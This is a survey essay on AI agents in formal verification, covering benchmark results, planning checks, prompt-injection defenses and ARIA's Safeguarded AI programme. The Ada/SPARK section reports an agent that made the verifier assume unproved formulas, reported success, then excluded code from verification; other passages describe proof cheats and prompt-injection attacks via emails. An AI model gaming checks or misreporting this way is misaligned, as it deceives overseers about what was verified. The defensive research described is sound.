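Agents running on older models were already good at proving programs correct in Lean. In an early experiment in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) gave several provers the specifications and programs from CLEVER and VERINA and asked only for proofs. The best was Numina-Lean-Agent, which adds search and discussion tools to Claude Code and ran on Claude Opus 4.5. It proved all 32 of the CLEVER problems that were free of errors and had a finished program, and 159 of VERINA's 183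 error-free problems (87%). Kimina-Prover, a model trained specifically for Lean proofs, proved 7 and 34. However, it had to write each proof in a single attempt, while the agents could revise theirs after reading Lean's error messages.

The same experiment partly checks a claim by Harmonic, which announced in a post cited by Zhao and colleagues that its prover Aristotle had reached 96.8% on VERINA. Sosso and colleagues measured 72% (132 of 183). They used their own version of the task, without the ordinary-language descriptions, and perhaps a different version of Aristotle, so neither figure refutes the other. But such a large gap is a good reason to wait for outside tests before relying on a developer's own score.

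### Writing code and proof for a given specification

When Bursuc and colleagues introduced their vericoding benchmark in 2025, Lean looked like the hardest of its three languages. Models solved over 80% of the Dafny problems, over 40% of the Verus problems and 27% of the Lean problems.

In the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) reran 423 problems from the Lean benchmark in May 2026, leaving out groups whose specifications were automatically translated from documentation or informal code. Yao first closely followed the original procedure, in which a model gets five tries and on each retry sees only its last failed program and the error messages. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6%, hardly more than the 22.5% GPT-5 solved in the original study.

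Yao then let the model reason before answering, keep the whole conversation from one try to the next, and search Lean's main mathematical library for useful lemmas. With up to 50 model calls per problem, GPT-5.4 solved 95.0%. Because Yao made these three changes at once, we can't tell how much each one helped. Extra tries alone don't explain the gain. With only ten calls, GPT-5.4 solved 60.3% while submitting about 3.5 programs on average, fewer than the five that the old procedure allowed. At list prices, those ten-call runs cost about 15 cents per problem.

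Yao also tried to beat this single agent with tree search, in which a parent agent starts sub-agents with different advice and decides which branch to continue. In the first version, each branch was a partly finished proof. In the final version, it was a whole conversation, including earlier lemma searches and error messages. The table gives the percentage of problems that GPT-5.4 solved.

| Model calls allowed | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
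|---|---|---|---|---|
| One continuous agent | 60.3 | 79.7 | 89.6 | 95.0 |
| Tree search over partial proofs | 43.7 | 51.5 | 58.9 | 67.8 |
| Tree search over conversations | 56.5 | 74.5 | 83.2 | 88.2 |

Sub-agents that started from a partial proof wasted many of their calls. They made 11.5 lemma searches for every program they submitted, compared with 5.3 for the single agent, and often repeated searches that others had already made. The final version fixed much of this. The hardest problems involve arithmetic on very large numbers. On these, the final version was slightly ahead of the single agent for a while, but with 50 calls it solved 72.6%, compared with the single agent's 87.1%.

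Scores on those hard problems also depend heavily on the number of calls allowed. The single agent had solved 20 of the 62 after 20 calls and 50 after 35. More calls helped weaker models less. With 50 calls per problem, GPT-5.4-mini solved 57.0% of the full set and Gemini 3 Flash solved 38.1%.

This isn't a fully independent replication, because Yao's supervisor, Max Tegmark, co-authored the original benchmark. But the set includes the VERINA problems, and GPT-5.4 solved 96.3% of them, close to the 93% (176 of 189) that Agarwal and colleagues reported for IDS. Two separate teams have found that current agents solve nearly all of VERINA when they get the specification and can choose the program.

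Results from March 2026 were lower. *WybeCoder* (2026) translates CLEVER into an imperative form, in which programs work by changing variables step by step, and corrects faulty specifications. Claude 4.5 Opus solved 62.1% of the problems with 16 agents per problem and 32 turns each. It solved 57.8% with 128 agents that split each proof into subgoals and took 8 turns each, even though this allowed twice as many turns in total. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet also did better without splitting, while Gemini 3 Pro did slightly worse. Together with Yao's results, this suggests that a strong model often gains more from working without interruption than from an elaborate division of labour.

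### The same algorithms in three languages

The vericoding benchmark can't show which language is easiest for a model, because its Dafny, Verus and Lean problems differ. Zhao and colleagues' AlgoVeri benchmark covers 77 classical algorithms, each with equivalent specifications in all three languages. In each table cell, the first number is the percentage of programs that the verifier accepted. The second is the percentage that also passed a check by a language model for cheating and for use of a simpler algorithm than the one requested.

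| Model and budget | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, 15 rounds of repair | 55.8 / 40.3 | 26.0 / 24.7 | 9.1 / 7.8 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, 8 rounds | 49.4 / 42.9 | 14.3 / 11.7 | 23.4 / 11.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, 10 runs of 15 rounds | 44.2 / 28.6 | 13.0 / 10.4 | 26.0 / 14.3 |

The judge rejected two kinds of program. Some relied on cheats, such as assuming a contradiction, from which anything follows. Others genuinely met the specification but left out something the description asked for. One of these tracked which items belong to the same group but omitted a standard shortcut that makes this fast. The specification has no speed requirement, so the verifier was right to accept the program.

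Dafny's lead has several causes. Zhao and colleagues sorted Gemini 3 Flash's errors by type over the 15 rounds:

- In Dafny, the model fixed its syntax and type errors within a few rounds and spent the rest on the logic, such as wrong invariants. Dafny also has unlimited whole numbers and manages memory itself, so there is less to prove.
- In Verus, syntax and type errors persisted to the end. A program has to follow Rust's strict rules and Verus's own at the same time, and models have seen little Verus code in training. Numbers have a fixed size and the program must control who may change which memory, which adds further conditions.
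- In Lean, the model often cited lemmas that don't exist. Even when it found a real one, it often failed to apply it correctly in the explicit proof that Lean requires.

Some of Lean's disadvantage may come from the test itself. To keep the specifications aligned, the researchers wrote some of them in a style that is unnatural in Lean. They also gave the model compiler messages but relied on it to recall lemma names, which a search tool like Yao's could look up. These two studies don't show how far such a tool would close the gap, because AlgoVeri's problems are harder than the other study's.

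The type of algorithm also mattered. Models did reasonably well on sorting and basic data structures, but solved almost no difficult graph problems in any language. Red-black trees illustrate why. These trees stay balanced by colouring nodes red or black so that every path from the root to a leaf contains the same number of black nodes. Inserting an item may rearrange only a few nodes at a time, and proving that one rearrangement keeps the items in order is fairly easy. But to prove the whole insertion correct, the model has to show that every path still contains the same number of black nodes.

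All of these models are older than GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, so the scores are probably out of date. We can't infer by how much from the rapid rise in scores on easier benchmarks.

### From a description to a proved program

The third task is closest to what users want and the hardest to score. One option is to keep a person involved. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (Wesselink et al., 2026) presents a workflow in which a human supervises a model from an algorithm's description to a verified Dafny program.

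CLEVER scores the task automatically, accepting a model's specification only if the model can prove it equivalent to a human-written reference specification. In the original evaluation, no system completed more than one of the 161 problems within the ten-minute limit. In their main study, Sosso and colleagues gave three newer agents up to one hour per task, or four hours for Kimi.

| | Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | Codex, GPT-5.4 | OpenHands, Kimi K2.5 |
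|---|---|---|---|
| All three parts, by CLEVER's rules (of 161) | 55 | 56 | 35 |
| Code and proof for a sound reference specification (of 78) | 70 | 72 | 53 |
| All three parts, with the agent's own valid specification (of 157) | 151 | 142 | 118 |

Under CLEVER's own rules, the agents solved at most about a third of the problems. Most of the failures were caused by errors in the benchmark. The researchers found 80 of the 161 reference specifications arguably wrong, and the CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding. More than half of the errors were slips in Lean notation, such as writing "P and Q" where the meaning was "if P, then Q". Four problems, one of which also had a faulty reference specification, were impossible to solve because of errors in parts the agents couldn't change. Two of these four depended on unsolved mathematical problems, including the Collatz conjecture.

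Agents can sometimes prove that a program meets a faulty specification. Claude certified 104 programs against the reference specifications, but the specifications for 34 of them were wrong. A raw score on this half of CLEVER therefore gives credit for some programs that do the wrong thing, and it also marks agents down for tasks they could not have completed.

A defensible specification can also fail comparison with a single reference, because the problem description may have two reasonable readings. A description that asks for the largest item in a list, for instance, may not say what should happen when the list is empty, and two specifications that treat this case differently aren't equivalent. Such mismatches occurred on 13 problems with sound references, and asking Claude to write up to four alternative specifications for each problem produced few additional matches.

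CLEVER can also accept two unrelated specifications as equivalent. Its equivalence theorem states that any program meets specification P on all inputs if and only if it meets specification Q on all inputs. If no program can meet either specification, both sides are always false, so the theorem is true whatever P and Q describe. Claude proved two equivalences between specifications that no program can meet.

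The last row of the table counts a problem as solved if, in at least one of two runs, the agent wrote a valid specification and proved a program against it. The agents judged validity themselves by comparing their specifications with the references. The researchers inspected Claude's judgements and found them reliable, but 151 of 157 is still weaker evidence than 70 of 78, where the specification was fixed in advance. On either measure, CLEVER no longer distinguishes between the two leading agents.

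### Specifying and proving existing code

Much existing software has no formal specification. A model can try to write one along with the proof, but none of the three tasks combines the two.

In *TrustedCode*, Danial and Khan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 translate ten short Python functions into the language of Why3, add contracts, and repair the result for up to ten tries. Functions with only if-else statements took 1.5 tries on average, those with for-loops 4, and those with while-loops 5.5. Bubble sort failed after ten tries. About half of the errors came from gaps in the model's knowledge, mostly of Why3's libraries. In several cases it called functions or whole libraries that don't exist. Another 30% were syntax errors.

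Why3 checks the translation, but nothing in this system proves that the translation behaves like the original Python. For binary search, the model couldn't express Python's decimal numbers correctly, tried real numbers, and finally succeeded with integers, so the proof is about a different program. For a function that sums an array, the model replaced the loop with recursion on the tenth try. Danial and Khan observe that the model uses the simplest specification when it can't prove a complex one, so their success counts probably overstate what it proved about the Python code. Newer models would no doubt make fewer errors with Why3, but the system still wouldn't prove that their translations match the Python.

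*VeriStruct* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2025) avoids translation by working directly on Rust with Verus. It fully verified ten of eleven data-structure modules from Verus examples and other people's code, and 128 of the 129 functions in the eleven modules.

One module is a ring buffer, a queue stored in a fixed array that wraps around at the end. Suppose the array has four cells, numbered 0 to 3, and the queue starts at cell 3 and ends just before cell 1. Its contents are cell 3 followed by cell 0. VeriStruct has a language model write several layers of annotation:

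1. A *view* describes the buffer as a plain sequence of items, here two, and a capacity of 4. Adding an item then means appending it to the sequence, whatever the positions in the array.
2. A *type invariant* states what is true of every ring buffer. The array isn't empty, and the start and end positions lie inside it.
3. Contracts describe each function in terms of the view. For example, the buffer is full exactly when the sequence has one item fewer than the capacity.
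4. Proof hints help Verus to confirm that the code meets the contracts.

The choice of view makes a large difference. Models sometimes proposed a view that just listed the array and the two positions, which is valid but means every contract has to handle the wrap-around again.

The user supplies the Rust code and a set of unit tests, and VeriStruct changes neither. Verus has to prove the tests' assertions from the generated contracts, which rules out contracts that guarantee nothing. If a test adds 7 to an empty buffer and asserts that it gets 7 back, the contracts must guarantee that result. Writing good tests took significant effort, so Sun and colleagues also used a language model for some of that work. One function remained unproved. The contracts for the others are known only to be strong enough for the tests, and could be too weak for behaviour that no test covers.

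### Security software in Ada/SPARK

The largest case comes from a German security company. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had agents write security software in SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada suited to verification. SPARK's verifier, GNATprove, uses Why3 to produce formulas for SMT solvers. The agents ran first on GPT-5.5 and later on Claude Opus 4.8, with no visible difference in quality.

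| Part | Lines of code | Formulas proved | What the proofs establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic library | 33,100 | 34,820 | correct results for SHA-2, SHA-3, AES and X25519; at least no run-time errors for the rest |
| Certificate authority | 17,300 | 2,696 | correct parsing; no run-time errors in code that handles signatures |
| TLS 1.3 and chat client | 15,000 | 3,496 | no run-time errors |
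| IKEv2, for private networks | 6,700 | 2,039 | no run-time errors |
| Hash map | 1,800 | 5,039 | correct results |
| SSH connection | 3,800 | 1,190 | no run-time errors |
| Total | 77,700 | 49,280 | |

A person wrote the hash map and its contracts, so the agents wrote about 75,900 lines of the code. The number of formulas is a poor guide to how much the proofs establish. The SSH code has over a thousand formulas, but none concerns whether the code follows the SSH standard.

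Philipp spent about 16 hours supervising three parts, the SSH prototype and two encryption schemes designed to resist quantum computers (ML-KEM and FrodoKEM), and the models cost €150. He chose between the agents' proposals and reviewed the work, but wrote no code or proofs. A junior developer had needed six weeks, or about 240 working hours, to write a comparable program and proof for FrodoKEM. Philipp spent about six hours supervising the agent on it, a 40-fold saving, or about 20-fold if we include review and preparing the agent's instructions.

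That ratio comes from one developer and one module, and Philipp calls it illustrative. The proof was that FrodoKEM has no run-time errors, while the seL4 proof covers what the whole kernel does. We can therefore infer little from the saving about how many of seL4's 20 person-years an agent could replace today.

Several defects remained in code that passed every proof. In the SSH code, the agent combined the ingredients of the encryption key in the wrong order. The opening exchange with OpenSSH, a widely used independent implementation, still worked because it doesn't use that key, but the first encrypted message failed. Two copies of the agent's program would have communicated without error, because both would have computed the same wrong key. In FrodoKEM, the agent wrote an encoding step that was correct only for the smallest of the standard settings. GNATprove accepted the code, which also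 passed the official tests for that setting, and only the tests for the larger settings exposed the mistake.

The agent also evaded the verifier. When it couldn't prove some formulas in an early version of ML-KEM, it inserted commands that made GNATprove assume them, and reported success. After Philipp prohibited this, it excluded many pieces of code from verification instead. A person has to review each exclusion because some are legitimate, such as those for code that communicates over the network. Aria's harness could block commands that bypass verification automatically because a Rocq proof never needs them.

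The proofs do not cover the security of the protocols, such as whether an attacker could read the messages. Nobody proved that the cryptographic code takes the same time whatever the secret key is, although tools tested for this because timing differences can leak the key. The proofs also leave out the compiler, which is unverified, and the operating system's source of random numbers.

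## Can an AI's plan be verified before it is carried out?

To prove anything about a plan, we need a *world model*, a formal description of how each action changes the agent's surroundings. This is because a plan's specification concerns its effects on something outside the plan, such as a customer's account, a file system or a power grid. A specification for a sorting function, by contrast, relates one list to another, and a verifier can reason about both directly. The world model may cover only the agent's software tools, or it may include physical equipment. Checking in advance also matters more for plans, because an agent can't unsend an email or restore a file that has no backup.

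### A plan in three steps

A *state* records the relevant facts at one moment, and an *action* changes the state. The action's *precondition* defines the states in which the agent may take the action. Its *effect* lists what changes, and everything else stays the same. An *invariant*, like a loop invariant, must be true at the start and after every action.

Suppose an agent has to move a shared folder from an old server to a new one, and users reach the folder through a web link. The world model contains three actions:

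| Action | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| copy | the old server has the folder and the new one has room | the new server has the folder |
| redirect | the new server has the folder | the link points to the new server |
| delete | the old server has the folder | the old server doesn't have the folder |

The goal is for the link to point to the new server and for the old server to no longer have the folder. The invariant is that the link points to a server that has the folder. At the start, only the old server has the folder, the link points there, and the new server has room. After "copy", both servers have the folder. After "redirect", the link points to the new server, and after "delete", only the new server has the folder. Each precondition is true when the agent needs it, the invariant is true in all four states, and the plan reaches its goal.

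The order "copy, delete, redirect" also satisfies every precondition and ends in the same state. But after "delete", the link points to a server without the folder, so the invariant fails. A checker that tested only the final state would accept this plan.

We can also work backwards from the goal, as with a program. Before "delete", both servers must have the folder and the link must point to the new server. Before "redirect", both servers must have the folder. Before "copy", the old server must have the folder, the link must point there, and the new server must have room. The agent has to establish these last three facts in the real world before it begins.

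The proof also relies on the effects in the table, which include the assumption that the tool always finishes copying. If the connection drops halfway through and the tool still reports success, "delete" destroys the only complete copy, even though the proof is valid.

### Checking the whole plan in advance

Meijer (2025), in *Guardians of the Agents*, proposes that an agent should have to supply a formal proof that its plan is safe before carrying it out. In his main example, a user asks an agent to fetch and summarise her emails. One email contains instructions to send the summary to an outside address without telling her. This is *prompt injection*, in which text that an agent should treat as data works as an instruction. An agent that reads the emails and then decides what to do next may follow the instructions in them.

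Meijer's design changes the order of events:

1. Before reading any mail, the model writes a complete workflow in a restricted format: fetch the emails, summarise them, return the summary.
2. A checker compares the workflow with a policy. The policy forbids any path from the fetched emails to the body of a message whose recipient is outside the user's company.
3. If the checker finds no such path, the system runs the workflow.

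The malicious email now arrives too late to add a step. A malicious tool description could still cause the model to include a step that sends the summary to an outsider, but the checker would find the forbidden path and reject the workflow.

In this example, a program-analysis tool such as CodeQL searches the workflow for the path, and the agent doesn't write a proof. The search is easy when the workflow is short and uses a fixed list of tools. Meijer suggests Z3 or Dafny for more complicated properties. He reports no experiments, and he notes that nobody has formally measured how planning everything first affects the quality of an agent's answers.

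In his second example, a user wants to delete foo.txt and bar.txt, and the model proposes deleting everything that matches `*.txt`. This plan is correct if the workflow's postcondition only requires the two files to be gone. Meijer's remedy is a *frame condition*, which states what must stay the same. He adds one to the deletion tool's contract, requiring files that don't match the pattern to remain. This doesn't exclude the bad plan, because the two files still disappear and the workflow's own contract permits the loss of others. The workflow also needs a frame condition, requiring every file except foo.txt and bar.txt to remain. The `*.txt` plan then fails, since there may be a third text file. Deleting the two files by name passes, and proving this requires the tool's frame condition.

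A planner can also use checks while it builds the plan. In *A Category-Theoretic Approach to Neural-Symbolic Task Planning with Bidirectional Search* (Qu, Wang and Law, 2025), a language model breaks a task into operations, and a search then works forwards from the start and backwards from the goal. The planner represents states as the objects of a category and operations as its arrows.

The planner enforces its constraints with *pullbacks*. For sets, the pullback of two functions f from A to C and g from B to C is the set of pairs (a, b) with f(a) = g(b). For example, let A contain the states the forward search has reached and B the states from which the backward search can reach the goal. If f and g both return the location, time and remaining fuel, the pullback contains exactly the pairs where the two halves of a plan fit together. If A and B are subsets of C and f and g leave every element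 unchanged, the pullback amounts to their intersection, the operation used to find p4 in the sorting table.

Recording resources in the state also allows limits to be enforced on a whole plan, such as the budget of 100 that no step-by-step filter could handle. After a step uses 60, only 40 remains, so a second step that needs 60 fails its precondition.

Across three planning domains, Qu and colleagues report completion rates up to 6.6% higher and action accuracy up to 9.1% higher than existing methods. Their planner also eliminated resource violations, which is expected because it rejects every step that breaks a resource constraint. The modest gain in completion is therefore more informative.

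Some requirements are matters of degree, such as how well one ingredient replaces another in a recipe. *Fuzzy Categorical Planning* (2026) keeps the strict check that a plan can be executed and adds a score for each softer requirement. It combines the scores along the plan and accepts the plan if the result reaches a threshold. The rule for combining scores becomes part of the specification. If two steps score 0.9 and 0.7, taking the minimum gives 0.7 and multiplying gives 0.63, so a threshold of 0.65 accepts the plan under the first rule and rejects it under the second.

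### Controlling what can influence an action

An agent can't always plan every step before it reads anything. To reply to everyone who has asked for a meeting, for example, it has to act on text from strangers. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents LLMbda, a small programming language for such agents. Every value has a label that marks it as untrusted, secret, both or neither. A result inherits the labels of everything that went into it, so the summary of a stranger's email is also untrusted. The conversation with the language model has a label too. Once a stranger's email enters it, the model's later replies count as untrusted. A program can avoid this by having the model read the email in a temporary copy of the conversation. Tools can check labels before they act, so a payment tool might refuse an untrusted account number.

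The central guarantee is a form of *noninterference*. Roughly, if two runs start with data that differ only in the secrets, someone who sees only the public results must not be able to tell which run produced them. Because a language model's replies are random, each public result must be equally likely in both runs. Likewise, changing untrusted inputs must not change the probabilities of trusted results. The guarantee is "termination-insensitive", meaning that whether a run finishes may still reveal something. Noninterference compares two runs, so it can't be expressed by an ordinary precondition and postcondition, which describe only one.

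Garby and colleagues proved in Lean that this holds for every program in the language, including code that the language model writes during the run. The proofs apply to the same interpreter that calls the model. Programmers can mark an untrusted value as trusted, and a second theorem shows that doing so doesn't weaken the protection of secrets.

A flaw in an earlier defence called CaMeL shows why a proof is useful. CaMeL also labels data, but it updates a variable's label only in the branch of the program that runs. Suppose a variable `rich` starts as true, and the program sets it to false if the user's secret bank balance is low. When the balance is high, that branch doesn't run, and `rich` keeps its public label. An injected instruction can then make the program send an email only if `rich` is true, and the email's arrival reveals that the balance is high.

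On the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark, an agent written in LLMbda resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks. Turning those checks on halved CaMeL's completion rate. The theorem doesn't guarantee a perfect score, because people still choose the labels and decide which tools check them. The researchers verified LLMbda's interpreter in advance, and it enforces the rules while the agent works, but LLMbda doesn't verify any particular plan before it runs.

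### Checking one action at a time

Many companies already have written rules for their staff, which could serve as specifications for an agent. Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026), in *interwhen*, use a strong language model to turn each rule into a short checking function. One rule is that the refund for a cancelled order must go to the original payment method. When the agent tries to cancel an order:

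1. Interwhen holds the action, because it would change the company's data.
2. It takes the refund account from the proposed action and looks for the original payment method in the record of the run so far.
3. The function compares the two. If they differ, interwhen blocks the action and tells the agent why.

The agent may try again, but after five corrections the system returns "No solution". Checks on the agent's reasoning run alongside it and interrupt only when they find a violation, so they add little delay.

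In one version, the language model also states each rule formally in Lean and proves that the checking function agrees with it on every input. People then have to review only the formal rules. But the proof doesn't cover the second step above, since a language model may have to find the values to compare. Bhat and colleagues found no errors in that step in 14,600 tool calls. Missing values may matter more. If a value is missing, the function returns "unknown", and they count a run as compliant as long as no rule returns "violated". By that definition, a refund could go ahead without a completed check.

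The main test used the telecom tasks in τ²-bench, a simulation of customer service. The agent ran on Qwen3-30B and received the customer's information at the start.

| Source of the checks | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| no checks | 32.2 |
| written policy | 42.1 |
| policy and past runs | 71.1 |
| policy, past runs and the customer's request | 87.7 |

Most of the improvement came from rules that weren't in the policy. The researchers examined a small number of runs and found, for example, that agents had to add exactly 2 GB of data where the policy allowed "at most" 2 GB. A small model also helped catch omissions by predicting from each request which actions a complete solution needs. Because the researchers improved the rules using runs on the benchmark itself, 42.1% is probably a better guide to what a written policy alone would achieve in a new setting.

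Lara and Sharma claim in *Introducing Interwhen* that the method lets even small models rival the accuracy of frontier models. Qwen3-30B with checks did beat GPT-5.4 Mini without them (71.5%), but GPT-5.4 Mini is itself a small model, and it reached 94.7% with the same kind of checks. Stronger models may also gain less from the checks, which raised the full GPT-5.4 only from 55.0% to 57.7% on a set of travel tasks.

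Bhat and colleagues also calculate when imperfect checks help. Suppose a run that complies with the policy goes wrong at each step with probability δ, and a run that has gone wrong recovers with probability γ. Over many steps, the share that comply approaches γ/(γ + δ), which is 67% if δ is 0.05 and γ is 0.1. If checks catch 80% of violations, give feedback that fixes 60% of those, and never raise a false alarm, the chance of recovery becomes 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5, and the share rises to 0.5/0.55, or 91%. False alarms reduce the benefit if the feedback pushes a correct run off course.

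Fixed rules catch only the mistakes that someone anticipated. Asked to split last night's dinner bill among the people who came, an agent may confirm the amount and the guest list but miss a message in which one guest cancelled. Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, address such cases with BlackSwan. It makes the model go through three stages before any action that changes data:

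- *Expect*: the model states what the action should achieve.
- *Suspect*: it lists specific ways in which the action could be wrong, such as "someone on the list didn't come".
- *Test*: it looks for evidence, using only actions that read data, and must confirm, dismiss or defer each suspicion.

A single confirmed suspicion blocks an action, and the model has to propose a different action. Deferred suspicions don't block actions. The table gives success rates on tasks in simulated phone and web applications (AppWorld), an online shop (WebShop) and a text-based household (ALFWorld). ReAct runs each action without checking it, while ACCORD looks for evidence that the action's conditions are satisfied.

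| Method | AppWorld, harder tasks | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 58.4 | 38.1 | 98.8 |
| ACCORD | 63.5 | not tested | 99.3 |
| BlackSwan | 84.7 | 50.8 | 99.5 |

The AppWorld figure for ACCORD comes from a reimplementation by Oh and colleagues, but ACCORD's developers reported 69.8%. There was almost no room for improvement on ALFWorld.

Oh and colleagues attribute the gains to looking for evidence against an action instead of evidence for it. Their comparison suggests that writing the list down before testing matters at least as much. Looking for problems scored 81.6% with a list fixed in advance and 72.7% without one, while looking for confirmation scored 76.0% with a list and 72.6% without.

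These checks are not a proof. The same language model is used to generate the suspicions and to evaluate them, and BlackSwan rejected the final action in only 20.7% of the tasks it failed. On three of the four models tested, it completed 1.4 to 2.3 times as many tasks as ReAct but cost 1.5 to 9.4 times as much.

### Safeguarded AI and the modelling of physical systems

The most ambitious attempt to prove plans safe in the physical world is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original aim, set out in *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), was a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system operate only within agreed safety limits. Dalrymple wanted a proven upper limit on the probability of harm for every plausible starting condition, rather than reliance on tests and attacks by experts.

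The work had three parts. AI systems would help experts build a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and write a safety specification. Other AI systems would search for a proof, which a formally verified program would check. Researchers would also train controllers that are easier to verify. The specification has to refer to a world model because harm happens in the world, not in the controller's output. The model is therefore part of the trusted base, so Dalrymple requires teams of people to audit it.

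The programme needed a language for combining very different models, such as continuous equations for a power grid and step-by-step rules for its software. ARIA turned to category theory because it offers general laws for building systems from parts. *Category Theorists in AI* (Baez, 2025) lists some of the projects ARIA funded. One used diagrams to describe random processes, and another developed "double categorical systems theory", a framework for modelling an AI system's surroundings. These projects mostly use category theory to compose models, and they don't present proposing and verifying as an adjunction.

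In late 2025, ARIA cancelled its plan to pay a separate team to develop the necessary AI skills. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple, explains that this no longer seemed worthwhile because general AI models had improved faster than he expected. Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a post on Baez's blog, reports that all but a few of the mathematical teams had also been cut off from the main project. The remaining work included software for programming with category theory and a general theory of building systems from smaller parts.

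Ammann published the revised thesis in May 2026 as the programme's new director (Ammann, 2026, *Safeguarded AI*). She gives two reasons for the revision. The first is the pace of AI progress, which led ARIA to move £18 million from training models to building tools for modelling and proof. The second is that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity. In the ARIA interview, Dalrymple suggests a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems.

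### Can a world model be accurate enough?

The main objection to this approach is that a proof about a world model covers the real system only if the model is right. For example, suppose a water tank overflows at 10 metres. Once a minute, a controller reads the water level, opens the inlet valve if the level is below 8 metres, and closes it otherwise. In the world model, the level rises by at most 1 metre per minute when the valve is open and doesn't rise when it is closed.

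If the level starts below 9 metres, it stays below 9, because from below 8 it can reach at most 9, and from 8 upwards the valve is closed. This invariant is a simple *barrier*, one of the certificates Ammann lists for physical systems. But if the real pump can add 3 metres per minute, the level could go from 7.9 to 10.9, and the tank would overflow despite the proof.

The usual reply is that in a bounded domain, a model only has to include everything that can happen, not predict exactly what will. The tank would be safe at any pump rate up to 2 metres per minute, because the level would end below 10 metres. It would also be safe at 1 metre per minute with a sensor that reads up to half a metre too low, because the level would stay below 9.5 metres. With both errors at once, the level could reach 10.5 metres. Engineers can measure such limits and leave a margin, but a margin on the pump's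 speed doesn't protect against a valve that sticks open.

The best evidence for the reply comes from software inside physical machines. Ammann points to HACMS, a US defence research programme that put formally verified components, including the seL4 microkernel, into real vehicles, one of them a manned helicopter. The components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. The test was demanding because attackers look for whatever the proofs left out. However, it tested whether people could hack the software, which can be modelled without describing wind or pilots.

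Perception makes verification harder. A planner that provably stops for every pedestrian in its world model can still hit a person whom the vision system has classified as a shadow. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, explain that a system can lose information when it turns sensor data into symbols, makes decisions using those symbols, or turns the decisions into movement. They argue that engineers should not assume symbolic world models are always correct. Components should report when their assumptions fail, and a monitor should be able to hand control to a simpler, verified controller.

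A monitor for the tank could permanently shut the valve if the level rose by more than 1 metre in a minute. It would probably detect the strong pump while the tank was still half empty. But it would act too late if the pump suddenly sped up at 7.9 metres, and it couldn't close a stuck valve. Zheng and colleagues present a research agenda without measurements, so their paper doesn't show how often such monitors would succeed on real roads.

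The reply is therefore most convincing for software tools, whose designers decide what each action does, and for equipment with measured limits and an independent backup. Even there, people have to write the rules correctly. The telecom policy in τ²-bench was incomplete even though the whole world was a simulation. For open environments such as city traffic, the evidence is much weaker. Dalrymple's reasons for ARIA's turn to cybersecurity were that software projects can have an effect sooner and give faster feedback, so the turn doesn't count against modelling physical systems. But it means that the original goal of proving an AI controller safe on something like a power grid will be tested later, if at all, because the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

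## What can still be wrong after a proposal passes?

Even when a sound verifier accepts a candidate, the specification may be too weak or differ from what the user asked for. The proof may be of a different statement, or rest on an assumption that nobody checked. The compiler or hardware may also not behave as assumed in the proof.

### Specifications that demand too little

"Ordered, and as long as the input" accepts a program that returns only zeros, and a verifier can report success after proving even less than that. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, split the usual "verified" rate into three separate measures:

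- *acceptance*: whether the verifier accepts the program;
- *binding*: whether the program's contract refers to the specification at all;
- *fidelity*: whether the specification describes what the user wanted.

Their example is a function that should return the largest number in a list. One file defines a condition called `MaxCorrect`, and another contains the function. Binding fails if the function's contract doesn't refer to `MaxCorrect`. Dafny then checks only basic matters, such as whether the function finishes, and will accept one that always returns 0. Fidelity fails if the contract does refer to `MaxCorrect` but the condition only requires the result to be at least 0. Dafny then still accepts 0 as the largest number in [5, 3, 7].

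To measure binding, the researchers rebuilt a published system in which a language model writes Dafny code that is then translated into Python. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on three sets of programming problems and searched each accepted program for a postcondition that names something defined in the specification.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny accepts the program (% of attempts) | 99.1 | 97.2 | 92.2 |
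| It has any postcondition (% of accepted) | 5.3 | 9.6 | 10.9 |
| A postcondition refers to the specification (% of accepted) | 1.9 | 2.7 | 2.3 |

The last row slightly overstates the problem because a meaningful contract that directly states "the result is 2x" fails the search, although a named condition that is always true passes it. The middle row is stronger evidence, since about nine in ten accepted programs placed no condition on their results. The likely cause is the original system's prompt, whose example has no postcondition. Dafny had proved very little about these programs, but many were still correct, and 92.6% of all attempts on HumanEval passed its standard tests.

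Vempaty and colleagues measured fidelity with their own system, VCG, which rejects any component that fails the binding check. On one set of Rust problems, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests, and on another, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed them. Some of these failures may come from the translation into Rust or from faulty tests.

A program can also be right while its specification is poor. On the second set, 1,316 programs were fully verified and passed the hidden tests. The researchers then turned each postcondition into a small program to test whether it accepted correct outputs and rejected wrong ones. Only 535 of the 1,316 (40.7%) passed this check and the benchmark's other checks, one of which compares preconditions. The rest were apparently correct programs whose specifications didn't properly describe the task.

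Trying a specification on wrong outputs is probably the best remedy relative to the effort it takes. A single example, the list [5, 3, 7] with the output 0, reveals that `MaxCorrect` is too weak. But such a test finds only the gaps that the chosen examples happen to expose.

### How well do models write specifications?

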